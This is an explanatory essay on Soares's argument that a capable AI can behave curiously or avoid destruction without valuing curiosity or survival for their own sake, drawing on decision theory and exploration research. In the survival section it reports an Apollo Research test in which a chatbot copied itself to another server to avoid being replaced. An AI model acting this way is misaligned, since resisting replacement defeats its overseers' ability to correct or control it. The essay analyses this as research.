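# Nate Soares's argument that a mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity

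## What Soares argued and the three meanings of curiosity

*A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* is a short essay about artificial intelligence that Nate Soares published in June 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and the risks of AI. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that spent years researching how to make very capable AI safe and now puts more of its effort into warning policymakers and the public. He became its executive director in 2015, and MIRI announced in 2023 that he had become its president. He argues that an AI which has to learn a great deal will probably have to do many of the things that curiosity makes people do, but that this doesn't mean it will be curious in the way people are or value curiosity for its own sake.

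Soares thought this was obvious to the forum's regulars, but he wrote it down because he kept meeting people elsewhere who missed it, including economists, technologists and longevity researchers. They tended to make one of two claims. One was that an AI must have a survival instinct, since caring about your own survival is practically what being alive means. The other was that an AI will surely be curious like us, because "if you're not curious, you can't learn." Some also hoped that a curious AI would keep humans around to study, which Soares rejected on separate grounds.

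### Three things called curiosity

Soares argues that people use the word "curiosity" for three things. Suppose a woman hears a knocking in her pipes. She runs the taps one at a time, puts an ear to the wall and works out that the knock comes each time the cistern upstairs finishes filling. This is *curious behaviour*, because she noticed something she hadn't predicted and investigated until she could predict it.

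She got out of bed because she felt an urge to know. That urge is a *curiosity drive*, a built-in mechanism that makes finding things out motivating in itself. Humans evolved this mechanism because the behaviour it caused was useful.

She may also value *curiosity for its own sake*, caring about discovery as part of a good life. She would think her life poorer if she never wondered about anything, and she would refuse a pill that removed her curiosity even if she got free plumbing in return. Soares counts this kind of curiosity as "Fun", his circle's term for the things that make life worthwhile.

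The next day a plumber comes and does everything she did, only better. He may feel no itch. He wants his fee and to be home by five, and he gets both by finding the cause of the knock. So the behaviour can occur without curiosity in either of the other two senses contributing to it.

A mind can also have the drive to investigate without valuing curiosity, though people find this harder to see in themselves. Soares returned to the subject with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their example is a raccoon fiddling with a sealed container in the trash. A person watching may recognise the raccoon's curiosity and feel some kinship with the animal. But that fondness, whether for one's own curiosity or the raccoon's, requires machinery in the human brain beyond the impulse to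 investigate.

Philosophers have two terms for the difference between the woman and the plumber. Something has *instrumental value* for an agent if the agent values it as a means to something else, and *terminal value* if the agent values it as an end. Opening a car door is almost purely instrumental, since you do it to get into the car. The If Anyone Builds It supplement observes that it would be strange to wish for a drug that made opening car doors delightful. The drug wouldn't make you any better at buying groceries, and might make you worse if you kept standing there opening and closing the door. Something with only instrumental value loses that value once it is no longer needed for the end, which gives a practical test for telling the two apart. The plumber stops looking once he knows what is wrong with the pipes, while the woman may well be up until four reading about water pressure.

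### Surviving without a survival instinct

Soares first made his argument about survival, where the steps are easier to follow. He used a line from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead."

Suppose an AI's only job is to bring coffee from a café across the road. It scores each plan by the probability that the coffee arrives and picks the plan with the highest score. If it runs straight through the traffic, there is, say, a one-in-twenty chance that a truck hits it. A wrecked machine can't bring coffee, so this plan scores at most 0.95. Waiting for the lights scores 0.999, so the AI waits. It avoids trucks because that makes the coffee more likely to arrive, although its scoring rule includes neither fear nor its own survival.

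A machine like this and a frightened animal would look much the same at the kerb. But if the coffee has already arrived, or a second machine is ready to finish the errand just as well, the coffee-fetcher has no reason left to get out of the way, while the animal still jumps. People are like the animal. One commenter on the post noticed that he cares little about spreading his genes, and that a million offspring wouldn't reconcile him to dying. Natural selection favoured avoiding death only because it helped our ancestors leave descendants, yet people now want to live regardless of whether it does. So in the one kind of mind we know well, a useful behaviour and a terminal value did turn up together, and I would guess this is why the inference Soares attacks feels so natural.

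The coffee example illustrates *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with very different goals tend to pursue some of the same means. A coffee-fetcher, a machine that proves theorems and a machine that manufactures paper clips have different goals, but each will do better if it keeps running and understands its surroundings. Soares wrote that anything that can reach distant targets can probably get past many kinds of obstacle with a margin of safety, and that its own destruction is a common obstacle. He therefore considers it right to picture an AI surviving, but he called picturing it as afraid of death "the bad kind of anthropocentrism."

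People who know the field well still confuse the two. In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a London audience about a chatbot that copied itself to another server when it learned that researchers meant to replace it. He concluded that such systems "want to survive like we do." Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) traced the story to transcripts from Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to advance renewable energy at all costs, then shown it an email explaining that the company was shutting it down because it no longer wanted that goal. Hinton said he had relied on a paragraph in the documentation for Anthropic's model Claude 4. When the magazine asked him whether Claude has a survival instinct, he answered that any sufficiently intelligent agent able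 to form subgoals will realise it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. This argument, known as instrumental convergence, is a good reason to expect the behaviour. But it doesn't show that these systems want to survive "like we do," because an agent that protects itself only for the sake of an assigned goal is in the coffee-fetcher's position.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that she doubts intelligent machines would even show the behaviour. A person asked to fetch a cup of coffee doesn't try to gather all the world's resources and make sure that nobody can stop them, and she sees no reason to assume that an intelligent machine would. Her example counts against the more extreme versions of convergence, but less against the modest version that Soares needs, since the person fetching coffee still looks both ways before crossing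 the road. If she is right about machines generally, the case for a survival instinct is even weaker, because the behaviour that was supposed to be evidence for it never appears.

### The argument, premise by premise

Laid out in steps, the reasoning that Soares rejects runs like this:

1. Achieving hard goals requires a lot of knowledge about the world.
2. Gaining that knowledge requires curious behaviour.
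3. So an AI that achieves hard goals will behave curiously.
4. Therefore it will care about curiosity for its own sake.

Soares accepts the reasoning about behaviour. He expects that a capable AI will probably need to notice when something surprises or confuses it, and to keep its attention there until it has an explanation it can use. He objects to the further conclusion that the AI will care about curiosity, because the premises concern only what an AI has to do.

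An argument is valid, in the logician's sense, when there is no possible situation in which its premises are true and its conclusion false. A single such situation, even a hypothetical and unlikely one, therefore shows that an argument is invalid. Suppose an AI investigates a surprise whenever it expects the answer to improve its later decisions enough to justify the time and effort, and otherwise drops the matter. Decision theorists call this improvement the value of information. Both premises are true of this AI, because it needs knowledge and gets it by behaving curiously, but the conclusion is false, because it doesn't value discovery for its own sake.

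The original remark, that the AI will be curious just like us because without curiosity it can't learn, has the same fault. It persuades by shifting between two meanings of "curious". If the word means curious behaviour throughout, the remark is plausible, but it shows only that the AI will investigate things. If it means curiosity for its own sake throughout, the reasoning is valid, but it assumes that nothing can learn unless it values discovery as an end, which is the claim in dispute.

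A defender could try to repair the argument by adding the premise that every mind that behaves curiously values curiosity for its own sake, but the AI just described is a counterexample. A more careful premise would be that AIs *of the sort people are likely to build* will usually come to value curiosity if they behave curiously. A merely possible machine doesn't refute this premise, which is a claim about what training tends to produce, and anyone who asserts or denies it needs evidence. One commenter on the post took roughly this line, arguing that powerful AIs will have curiosity drives by default because such drives are so useful for learning. A defender would still have to show that an AI with such a drive would care about discovery as part of a good life.

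Soares also doubted the conclusion itself, though only in a parenthesis, where he wrote that the step is not valid "and I suspect it's false." One coherent counterexample is enough to show that the step is invalid, and he has one. His suspicion is a guess about real AIs. If a laboratory built an AI that loved discovery for its own sake, the guess would be wrong, but the four steps above would still be invalid. The coffee example can't support the guess, since it shows only that the behaviour could arise another way.

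### What he left open

Soares hedged the post more heavily than its title suggests. He allowed that an AI might develop "something vaguely like a human drive or instinct" instead of reasoning its way to survival as the coffee-fetcher does. The If Anyone Builds It supplement makes a similar concession about curiosity. Large language models might end up with some useful strategies mixed into their terminal values, as happened with humans, and an AI rewarded early in training for exploring at random might acquire its own instincts about what is worth finding out. But Yudkowsky and Soares think it very unlikely that those instincts would match the human emotion of curiosity.

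Soares also distinguished knowing about an emotion from being motivated by it. A language model trained on human writing has to learn about fear to predict what frightened people say, but it can do so without being motivated by fear, just as a novelist can understand murder without wanting to kill. Soares didn't rule out that a model also contains some process analogous to an emotion, but that process might not be connected to whatever steers the model's actions in the way fear is in a person. So a model's fluent talk about dread or wonder is poor evidence of what it is trying to do.

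In a footnote, Soares addresses readers who make the opposite mistake and suspect that it is anthropomorphic to imagine a machine caring about any particular objective. He replies that it's hard to achieve goals without, in some very general sense, trying to achieve them, so he expects useful general-purpose AI to do something like pursuing goals. He doesn't expect it to do so through human-style feelings. The chess program Stockfish, for example, beats the best human players and works towards checkmate in any sense that matters to its opponent, but it is neither happy nor sad about the result.

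Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist at the Basque research foundation Ikerbasque, would disagree. He told Quanta Magazine that real caring begins with a body that must constantly keep itself going, and that a system that cared about anything would care about existing before it cared about your errand. On this view, self-preservation could never be a mere subgoal, and a robot that cared might refuse if you asked it to go to Mars. He may be right about what it takes to care the way living things do, but the coffee-fetcher doesn't have to care in that sense. It has to rank plans and reject the bad ones, which Stockfish does without a body.

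### Is the point obvious, or already Marr's?

One reader commented that the point was obvious but worth making explicit, and saw it as a case of a broader principle that any given behaviour can occur without qualia (the felt qualities of experience, such as what pain is like to the one in pain) and with motivations unlike a human's. The part about motivation is a fair summary, but the argument doesn't depend on qualia. An AI might have rich experiences and still value discovery only as a means, or have no experiences and still pursue discovery as an end, and the four steps fail in either case. The point was apparently not obvious to everyone, since Hinton gave his lecture two years after the post.

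Another commenter asked whether Soares was recreating David Marr's levels of analysis. Marr, a neuroscientist who died in 1980, held that one can describe an information-processing system at three levels: what problem it solves, what representations and procedures it uses, and what physical machinery carries them out. Two chess programs, for example, can both find a good move by quite different procedures. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020) applies the scheme to AI systems. The neuroscientist Jonathan Pillow once revered the three levels but later argued against them in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework for neuroscience* (2024). Soares's argument doesn't depend on that dispute, because it requires only that different procedures can do the same job.

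The comparison fits part of the post very well. Working out what is going on in the world is a problem, and an evolved urge to know is one procedure for getting a brain to work on it. Explicitly calculating which facts will prove useful is another. Curiosity for its own sake fits less well, because an agent that values discovery as an end is solving a different problem in Marr's terms. It will go on investigating after the answers have stopped being useful for anything else, and it will give up some of its other goals to do so. It can therefore look like an agent that seeks knowledge only for its usefulness until more knowledge stops being useful, after which the two can behave very differently.

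## How a mind can seek information without valuing it for itself

Knowledge stops being useful to an agent when it can no longer change what the agent does, and decision theorists have a formula that makes this exact. Write $a$ for an action, $s$ for the fact the agent doesn't yet know, and $U(a, s)$ for how well the action turns out if the fact is $s$. The value of learning $s$ before acting is

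$$\text{value of information} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_a U(a, s)\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[U(a, s)\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over the possible values of $s$, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is, and $\max_a$ picks out the best available action. The first term is the average result if the agent learns $s$ before choosing, so that it can take the best action in each case. In the second term the agent has to choose without learning $s$, so it takes the action with the best average result. The difference is what the agent gains by looking before it chooses. Leaving aside the resources used in looking, this can't be negative, since an agent that has learned $s$ can still take the action it would have taken otherwise.

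Suppose an agent may open one of two boxes. Box A holds $50 for certain. Box B holds $100 with probability 0.4 and is otherwise empty. Without more information, the agent opens A, because B averages only $40. If it can peek into B first, it will take the $100 when it is there and otherwise open A, which averages 0.4 × $100 + 0.6 × $50 = $70. The peek raises the agent's average from $50 to $70, so the agent will pay for it only if it costs less than $20.

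If B's prize drops to 45, the agent is just as unsure as before about what B holds, but A is better either way. The peek changes no decision, so it is worth 50 − 50 = 0.

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had agents built on language models use this kind of calculation to decide whether to ask the user a question. The calculation compares the likely improvement in the agent's choice with the bother to the user, and has no term for the value of finding out for its own sake. In tests on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives.

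### Telling a calculation from a drive

Suppose a second agent faces the same boxes but also values discovery itself at 5. If B's prize is 100, it will pay up to 25 for the peek. At a price of 15 both agents buy, so an onlooker can't tell them apart. If the prize is 45, the second agent will still pay up to 5, while the first won't pay anything. So one way to test whether an agent values discovery itself is to offer it, at a small price, information that can't affect any decision.

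Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016), in *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, ran this test on people. While participants waited for the result of a lottery that paid 20 cents or nothing, with even odds, they could watch either five cards that foretold the result or five that were uninformative. The informative cards cost between 0 and 5 cents, deducted from any winnings, and seeing them could not change the outcome. Participants chose them on 44 per cent of trials, less often as the price rose, and gave up about 3 per cent of the money available. The researchers then fitted two models to each participant's choices, one in which information has only instrumental value and one that added a dislike of staying uncertain. The second model fitted better for 37 of the 40 participants.

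People will also accept pain to get information. In *When knowledge hurts*, Bode, Sun and colleagues (2023) offered 40 participants the result of a coin flip in exchange for a burst of heat on the forearm. The participants received their winnings whether or not they chose to learn the result. Even at the highest of three heat levels, which they had rated as high pain, they accepted the heat in nearly half of the trials.

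These experiments show that people want information beyond any use they have for it, which is what a curiosity drive would produce. They are weaker evidence that people love discovery. In the model that fitted best, Bennett's participants were buying relief from uncertainty. Scores on a curiosity questionnaire didn't predict how often Bode's participants chose to know, but when the pain was low, more anxious participants chose to know more often than less anxious ones. Someone could therefore want information they can't use without caring about discovery as part of a good life.

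Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, proposed a similar test for AI agents. Testers give the agent several actions of about equal value for its task and see whether it prefers the most informative one. They then switch off whatever internal signal rewards it for learning and see whether the preference disappears. The testers need to count later benefits as part of an action's value, because an action that does nothing for the task now may reveal a fact that helps ten steps later. An agent that only calculates value for the task will prefer that action, and testers who ignore the later benefit will mistake its foresight for curiosity.

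An agent that calculates poorly can also fail the test, by spending resources on useless facts that it wrongly expects to need. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) presents a benchmark for agents that must ask a person for missing facts. It measures a hidden fact by how much a plan can lose while the fact stays unknown, and it adds "twins" as controls for facts that would leave the plan unchanged. If an agent keeps asking about such facts after someone has shown it that they make no difference, miscalculation becomes a less likely explanation.

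### The odd patch of dirt

The boxes make the calculation easy, because the agent knows everything that B might hold. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a harder case in the If Anyone Builds It supplement. You notice an odd patch of ground. You have no reason to think it matters, but you dig because you want to know what's there, and you find buried treasure. You had no particular benefit in mind, so it seems that no calculation would have justified digging, and that a mind without curiosity would have walked past.

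Soares argues that human curiosity reflects how useful it has tended to be to investigate different things. A squawk from the bathroom makes people very curious, a discoloured patch of ground makes them slightly curious, and whether their hand is still attached to their wrist doesn't make them curious at all. Evolution set those levels by results, and a mind could look at the results and decide for itself when to investigate. It needs to know roughly how often investigating similar oddities has turned up something useful, and how useful, but not what it will find this time. If two discoloured patches in every thousand hide something worth 1,000 units of effort, digging up a patch is worth 2 units on average, so the agent digs when digging takes 1 unit and walks on when it takes 3.

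Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that evolution set the level of human curiosity very well. For a long time people were content to explain lightning as Thor's anger, and students today are often bored by the far more useful mathematical explanation.

Soares's argument works when the mind has records of similar oddities, its own or someone else's. When the mind meets something wholly new, it must generalise from distant cases, as human instinct must too. Someone must also have investigated many oddities to produce those records, which is a problem for a machine at the start of its training.

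A mind also has to notice when something is odd, and AI agents can fail to do this even when useful information is labelled. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted complete solutions where agents would come across them. In one set of everyday digital tasks, such as managing email, a help page listed a command that returned the full solution. OpenAI's model gpt-oss-120b saw that page in 97.5 per cent of attempts and used the command in 0.5 per cent. By the formula, trying the command was worth a great deal and took almost no effort. A second model, set to read the agents' reasoning, found no case of an agent avoiding the solution as a trap, so suspicion doesn't explain the failure. The reasoning usually didn't mention the solution at all.

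The same model did better on command-line tasks. With long reasoning and an instruction to investigate every file it found, it opened or ran the planted solution in 37 per cent of attempts. Shortening the reasoning lowered this to 11 per cent. With long reasoning but without that instruction, the figure was 29 per cent, and it fell to 23 per cent when the researchers also removed a general instruction to explore before acting. Longer reasoning and instructions don't give a model anything like an urge to know, so the result supports Soares's view that curious behaviour can have other causes. But even at its best, the model ignored most of the solutions it came across. The researchers tested models from 2025, and newer ones may notice more.

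### When does a rule of thumb become a drive?

An agent that has learned to investigate every squawk may stop doing the calculation each time and simply go and look. The agent is then harder to distinguish from an animal with a curiosity drive. Their origins don't separate them. *Metacognition of curiosity*, a paper by psychologists, defines curiosity as a desire for information that brings no immediate tangible benefit. It also raises the possibility that people acquire this desire, through evolution or as they grow up, because information is generally useful, which would make the drive a rule of thumb that has become fixed.

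A better way to tell a drive from a rule of thumb is to check whether the habit still depends on its results. An agent that digs by a rule of thumb should stop once it learns that a surveyor has scanned the field and found nothing under any of the patches. Bennett's participants behaved as if they had a drive. They knew that the outcomes were fixed in advance and that their choice of cards couldn't help them win, yet they chose the informative cards about as often in the seventh block of trials as in the first.

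Many agents would fall in between, such as one that revises its habits slowly or revises only some of them, so the difference can be a matter of degree. Soares's logical point still holds, but his guess about real AIs becomes harder to check, because training might produce habits that nobody can confidently place in either category.

### Boredom and the cheesecake

Boredom seems to do a similar job to curiosity, since a mind that never tired of anything might do the same thing forever and miss something better. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with decision theory's trade-off between exploration (trying options to learn about them) and exploitation (using the best option known so far). In the textbook version, an agent faces a row of levers with unknown payouts and doesn't have time to pull them all. It does best by trying some, estimating how much the payouts vary, and then staying with one lever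 until time runs out.

Their example is a superintelligence that wants only to eat tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to make it from. It can't calculate the best recipe in advance, so it spends its first million years using up one galaxy to try every plausible kind, never the same one twice. When the expected improvement from another recipe becomes negligible, it abruptly stops experimenting, turns the remaining galaxies into the tastiest cheesecake it has found, and eats only that kind until the end of time.

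The eater experiments early because a better recipe is worth the gain in taste multiplied by the number of cheesecakes still to come. At the start, that number is so large that even a slim chance of a small improvement justifies another trial. The eater knows that a person would find the rest of its existence unbearably dull, but this gives it no reason to change.

The switch depends on Yudkowsky and Soares's stated assumptions that a recipe stays as tasty as it was when the eater tried it and that the eater's preferences don't already include a penalty for boredom. If the taste of each recipe changed over time, the eater would have to keep sampling, and from outside it would look much more like a restless human. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the example as a simplification and don't expect a real superintelligence to have such a simple goal.

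### When curiosity pays

Soares expects a capable AI to need curious behaviour, but the essayist Gwern Branwen doubts that an individual machine always needs even that. In a reply to Soares's post, which Branwen also published on his own website as *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, he argues that a system in training learns whatever raises its reward, so it will pick up curiosity, like any other ability, only if it helps.

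He thinks curiosity helps only under certain conditions. The world must contain enough novelty that neither evolution nor training can settle everything beforehand, but not so much that what an agent learns goes out of date before it can act on it. The agent must be able to use what it learns, which is why plants are never curious. It must live long enough for the benefits of learning to make up for the time and effort spent, and he points out that the young are much more curious than the old. It also needs a memory.

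Machines can escape these conditions more easily than animals can. A kitten has to learn to pounce by trial and error, because nobody can copy a grown cat's brain into its skull. The makers of a robot cat could copy a trained network into every new body, and the robots could pool their experience. They could also learn from records of human behaviour, including video of people doing things such as idiotic stunts, of which Branwen thinks there must be hundreds of thousands of years. They could practise in simulation. They could also explore by acting at random some of the time, which he says works surprisingly well.

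Branwen's strangest substitute for curiosity is a population of "zealous closed-minded fanatics". Each agent commits to one hypothesis and acts on it until it succeeds or is destroyed, and the shared model learns from what happened. The population explores very efficiently, though no member investigates anything. Branwen also describes an agent trained across many simulated worlds that has learned exactly when information is worth having. It might look curious to a naive observer, but it "places zero intrinsic value on information" and would ignore any mystery whose solution didn't serve its goals.

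Some of these substitutes depend on curiosity elsewhere. The videos of stunts exist partly because people's curiosity drove them to try things out. Pooling helps most when many copies face similar problems, and less when no copy has met the problem before. Branwen's reply doesn't refute Soares's premise that learning takes some form of exploration, because even if a single machine doesn't explore, other machines or people still have to.

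### Exploring with no reward for exploring

A single agent can work like the crowd of fanatics by using *Thompson sampling*, a method from 1933. A gambler can use it to choose between slot machines with unknown odds. For each machine, he keeps a range of beliefs about how often it pays. Before every pull, he draws one guess at random from each range, plays the machine with the highest guess, and updates his beliefs based on the result. A machine he has hardly tried has a wide range, so he sometimes draws a high guess for it and plays it. As he gathers evidence, the ranges narrow and he settles on the best machine.

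In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) compared this method with an agent that had no built-in reason to explore, such as a curiosity bonus (extra reward for reaching novel or surprising states). They fine-tuned a small language model, Llama 3.2, to estimate the value of each available action from a record of recent play, and the agent took the action with the highest estimate.

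In one task, the agent chose among three slot-machine arms whose odds stayed fixed for 30 episodes on average and then changed. On a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect play scores 1, it scored 0.704, against 0.614 for Thompson sampling. Rentschler and Roberts expected the agent to score higher because Thompson sampling optimizes for long-run results and leaves room for improvement in short games. In the other task, the agent crossed a gridworld, a small map of squares with holes to avoid, and earned more the sooner it reached the goal. It scored 0.670 on that task.

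They then removed the conditions they thought exploration depended on, one at a time. Memory here means the number of tokens (small units of recorded play) the model could look back over.

| What Rentschler and Roberts changed | Three arms | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (30 episodes per task on average, memory of 1,024 tokens) | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 episodes per task | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| 3 episodes per task | 0.325 | 0.254 |
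| 1 episode per task | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| Memory of 256 tokens | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| Memory of 64 tokens | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| Memory of 32 tokens | −0.052 | not reported |

When tasks hardly ever repeated, or the agent forgot almost everything, it did no better than random play. This fits two of Branwen's conditions, that the agent can remember what it finds and that the world stays the same long enough for the finding to be useful. The agent needed more memory in the gridworld because the episodes there were longer.

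The researchers predicted that exploration would vanish without long-term reward. In the main runs, training gave an action credit for rewards in later episodes, so the agent could learn to make a poor pull now for the information it revealed. Without that credit, the agent has no incentive to learn anything for later. The score fell from 0.670 to 0.408 in the gridworld, but to the researchers' surprise, it barely changed in the three-armed bandit.

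Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the model was accidentally doing a rough version of Thompson sampling. Its estimates varied with the details of the record it was given, much as if it were drawing guesses at random, and its choices became more predictable as it gained experience. They concede that they have no theory to establish this. If they are right, the agent found the best arm without a drive to explore or a calculation of what exploring was worth. Amayuelas and colleagues would call this stochastic exploration, not curiosity, because the agent doesn't pick actions for what it expects to learn from them. It is also very different from noticing a surprise and working out the cause.

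The experiment has several limits besides the small size of its tasks. Rentschler and Roberts mostly inferred exploration from reward, reasoning that an agent that doesn't explore will get stuck with a poor option. They also mapped where the agent went in one gridworld and interpreted the map as showing wide exploration that later narrowed. But in the first three episodes the agent spent 85 per cent of its time on the starting square and the one beside it, and in some runs it never found the goal or wasted its moves walking into walls.

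They also didn't test whether the agent would give something up to get useless information. Without that test, nobody can rule out that training led it to value information for its own sake to some degree, as evolution led us to.

The agent also didn't gather its own training data. A program had chosen every action in that data at random, and the researchers filled the model's memory with more random play before each test. Because they had done the early exploring for the agent, the experiment doesn't show how well it would have learned if it had started with no data and had to find the first reward itself.

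## Whether learning requires a curiosity drive, and whether the drive lasts

Soares's argument is hardest to defend at the start of training. One commenter on *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* expected powerful AIs to have curiosity drives by default. The commenter accepted that a superintelligence could plan its way to curious behaviour, but asked, "how do you get there?" A system that knows nothing can't calculate what information is worth, because it has no idea what it might find or what it could do with it. The commenter thought curiosity drives solve this problem by adding to a system's rewards, so that it improves through free play.

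Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn the way brains do, thinks such an AI would need a curiosity drive to become intelligent at all. He calls this a bootstrapping issue, and he still held that view in January 2026. In his account, more than nine-tenths of the human brain by volume learns from scratch, producing rubbish at first and improving over a lifetime. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, steers it with rewards. A squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts, and a person's might reward gaining status. Byrnes calls the sources of these rewards innate drives, and he thinks few besides curiosity are necessary for intelligence. He excludes sympathy and guilt because he has known intelligent people with very little of either.

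But Byrnes thinks the machine needs the drive only early on. Once it knows a lot about the world, a machine trying to invent a better solar cell will look for new information and pursue surprises because experience has taught it that this helps with inventing things. By then, its makers could probably turn the drive off. People also seek information for practical reasons. Byrnes has read very boring books because they would help him achieve a goal, even though his curiosity drew him elsewhere. So he and Soares agree that a mature AI doesn't need the drive.

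Another forum user worried that an AI without a curiosity drive might stop updating its decisions. In a burning house, it might overlook a fire hose or fail to notice that the floor was hot. Byrnes replied by imagining two people arguing about chess programs. One insists that a program needs an innate drive to protect its queen, because the queen is important and situations change. The other says the program can learn from experience that losing the queen is usually bad, or work out the consequences in each case. Byrnes sides with the second, because AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, plays superbly without such a drive. He argued that a smart enough AI would likewise notice that it was failing to update its decisions and correct the problem.

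This example may prove more than Byrnes wants. AlphaZero learned what a queen is worth by starting from random play, with only the results of games as its reward, so a machine might learn the worth of curiosity from nothing in the same way. One reason it might not is that chess gives beginners an unusual amount of feedback, since every game ends in a result, even when a hopeless player plays against itself. AlphaZero's programmers also built exploration into its search, which gives extra weight to moves it has rarely tried. A machine that almost never receives a reward, and whose makers haven't built in any exploration, may never learn that exploring is useful.

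### Paying a machine to be surprised

*Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game from 1984, became the standard example of this problem. The player scores no points until they climb down ladders, jump over a rolling skull and reach a key, and an agent that presses buttons at random almost never gets that far. Reinforcement learning trains a system by strengthening whatever behaviour earns a numerical reward, so it has nothing to strengthen until the agent reaches the key.

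A curiosity bonus gives the agent something to earn in the meantime. In a method that Deepak Pathak and colleagues published in 2017, the agent also tries to predict what it will see next, and the bonus measures how wrong it was. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the formula as

$$\text{bonus} = \lVert \hat{\phi}(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2,$$

where $s_{t+1}$ is the next state of the game, $\phi(s_{t+1})$ is a compressed description of it, and $\hat{\phi}(s_{t+1})$ is the agent's prediction of that description. The predictor keeps learning, so a room pays less each time the agent visits it, and the agent has to go somewhere new to earn more.

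In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues published a simpler version called random network distillation. A fixed network with random settings turns each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce the list. The second network does badly on screens unlike those it has trained on, so its error is a rough measure of novelty. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes the bonus as high for new states and falling as the second network learns. An agent using this method scored higher than the average human player on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

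An agent that earns reward for prediction errors can get stuck on anything it can't learn to predict. Isegoria's blog post *Thoughtful curiosity builds knowledge, and knowledge builds thoughtful curiosity* quotes the usual example, the noisy TV problem. A curious robot quickly learns to find its way through a maze, but if one wall has a television showing random images, the robot stops to watch, because it can't predict the next image and so keeps earning reward.

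Random network distillation is less vulnerable because it doesn't have to predict what comes next. If the television shuffles the same ten pictures, the second network soon learns all ten and the bonus fades, while Pathak's agent keeps failing to predict which picture will follow. A television that kept showing new kinds of pictures could still keep the bonus from fading.

Byrnes worries that a machine with only a curiosity drive might spend eternity finding deeper and deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds, and ignore people and technology completely. He therefore expects it would also need a push towards useful subjects, like the one that seems to draw newborn babies to faces and speech.

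These bonuses are also a poor match for curious behaviour as Soares describes it, which ends in an explanation. The woman with the knocking pipes investigated so that the noise would stop surprising her, whereas Pathak's agent gets a bonus for being surprised and a smaller one once it can predict what happens.

### Bonuses for language models

Before language models receive any reward, they learn to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing. In the reinforcement learning that follows, a model might try a maths problem several times, and training then strengthens the attempts that reached the right answer. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) surveyed this later stage in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* and found that exploration comes mainly from randomness in the model's choice of words, sometimes with an extra term that keeps those choices from becoming too predictable.

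Some researchers have also added a curiosity bonus. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on maths problems and gave it extra reward for surprising answers, measured by how low a probability the model assigned to its own words. They capped the bonus at a fraction of the ordinary reward so that the model couldn't gain by writing strange answers instead of correct ones. The table gives the model's average score, out of 100, on four sets of maths problems.

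| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 9.2 |
| Reinforcement learning without a bonus | 48.2 |
| With a bonus that stays constant | 48.2 |
| With a bonus that shrinks steadily | 48.7 |
| With a bonus that shrinks along a curve | 49.7 |
| With a strong early bonus, then none | 50.6 |

The constant bonus didn't raise the average, and the best schedule was the one Byrnes's account would suggest, a strong bonus early in training and none later. But even the best bonus added only 2.4 points to the 39 that reinforcement learning added without it. On each of the two hardest sets, which have 30 competition problems apiece, the gain was about 2.5 points, or less than one extra problem.

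The bonus had a clearer effect on the model's confidence. In ordinary training, the model eventually became as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. With the bonus, it remained less confident when it was wrong, because the bonus made confident mistakes score lower than less confident ones.

Yang and colleagues point out that a model rewarded for improbable words can raise its score by writing incoherently, which parallels the noisy television problem. Other methods therefore score whole lines of reasoning. *Count Counts* (2025) gives a bonus for lines of reasoning that the model has rarely produced, while *ExTra* (2026) measures novelty by how far apart the answers are in meaning. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) offers bonuses for usefulness and diversity. INTUITOR almost reverses the idea, since it rewards only the model's certainty about its own answers. Yang and colleagues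 found no study that compared the methods in their survey on a shared test, so it is hard to know which work best.

For language models, then, people have done most of the bootstrapping, because the models start with what curious humans found out and wrote down. Qwen3-4B made most of its progress in maths without any curiosity bonus. This refutes the general claim that a machine can't learn without a curiosity drive of its own, but not Byrnes's claim, which is about machines that learn from scratch. When a reader asked him whether developers could start with a trained language model instead of rewarding curiosity, he replied that he had proposed something similar himself.

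Human writing may not be enough for a system to solve problems that nobody has solved. Successes on those problems could become as rare as they are in *Montezuma's Revenge*, and a bonus might be useful again. But by then the system might know enough to judge for itself what is worth investigating, like the machine working on solar cells.

### What a bonus leaves behind

Even if developers trained a powerful AI with a strong curiosity bonus, that wouldn't determine what the AI valued. A reward is a number that the training program uses to adjust the network, which affects which habits form. The program stops calculating it when training ends, whereas in Byrnes's account a person's brainstem keeps sending rewards for life. The trained network behaves in ways that earned the bonus during training, and many different motives could produce that behaviour.

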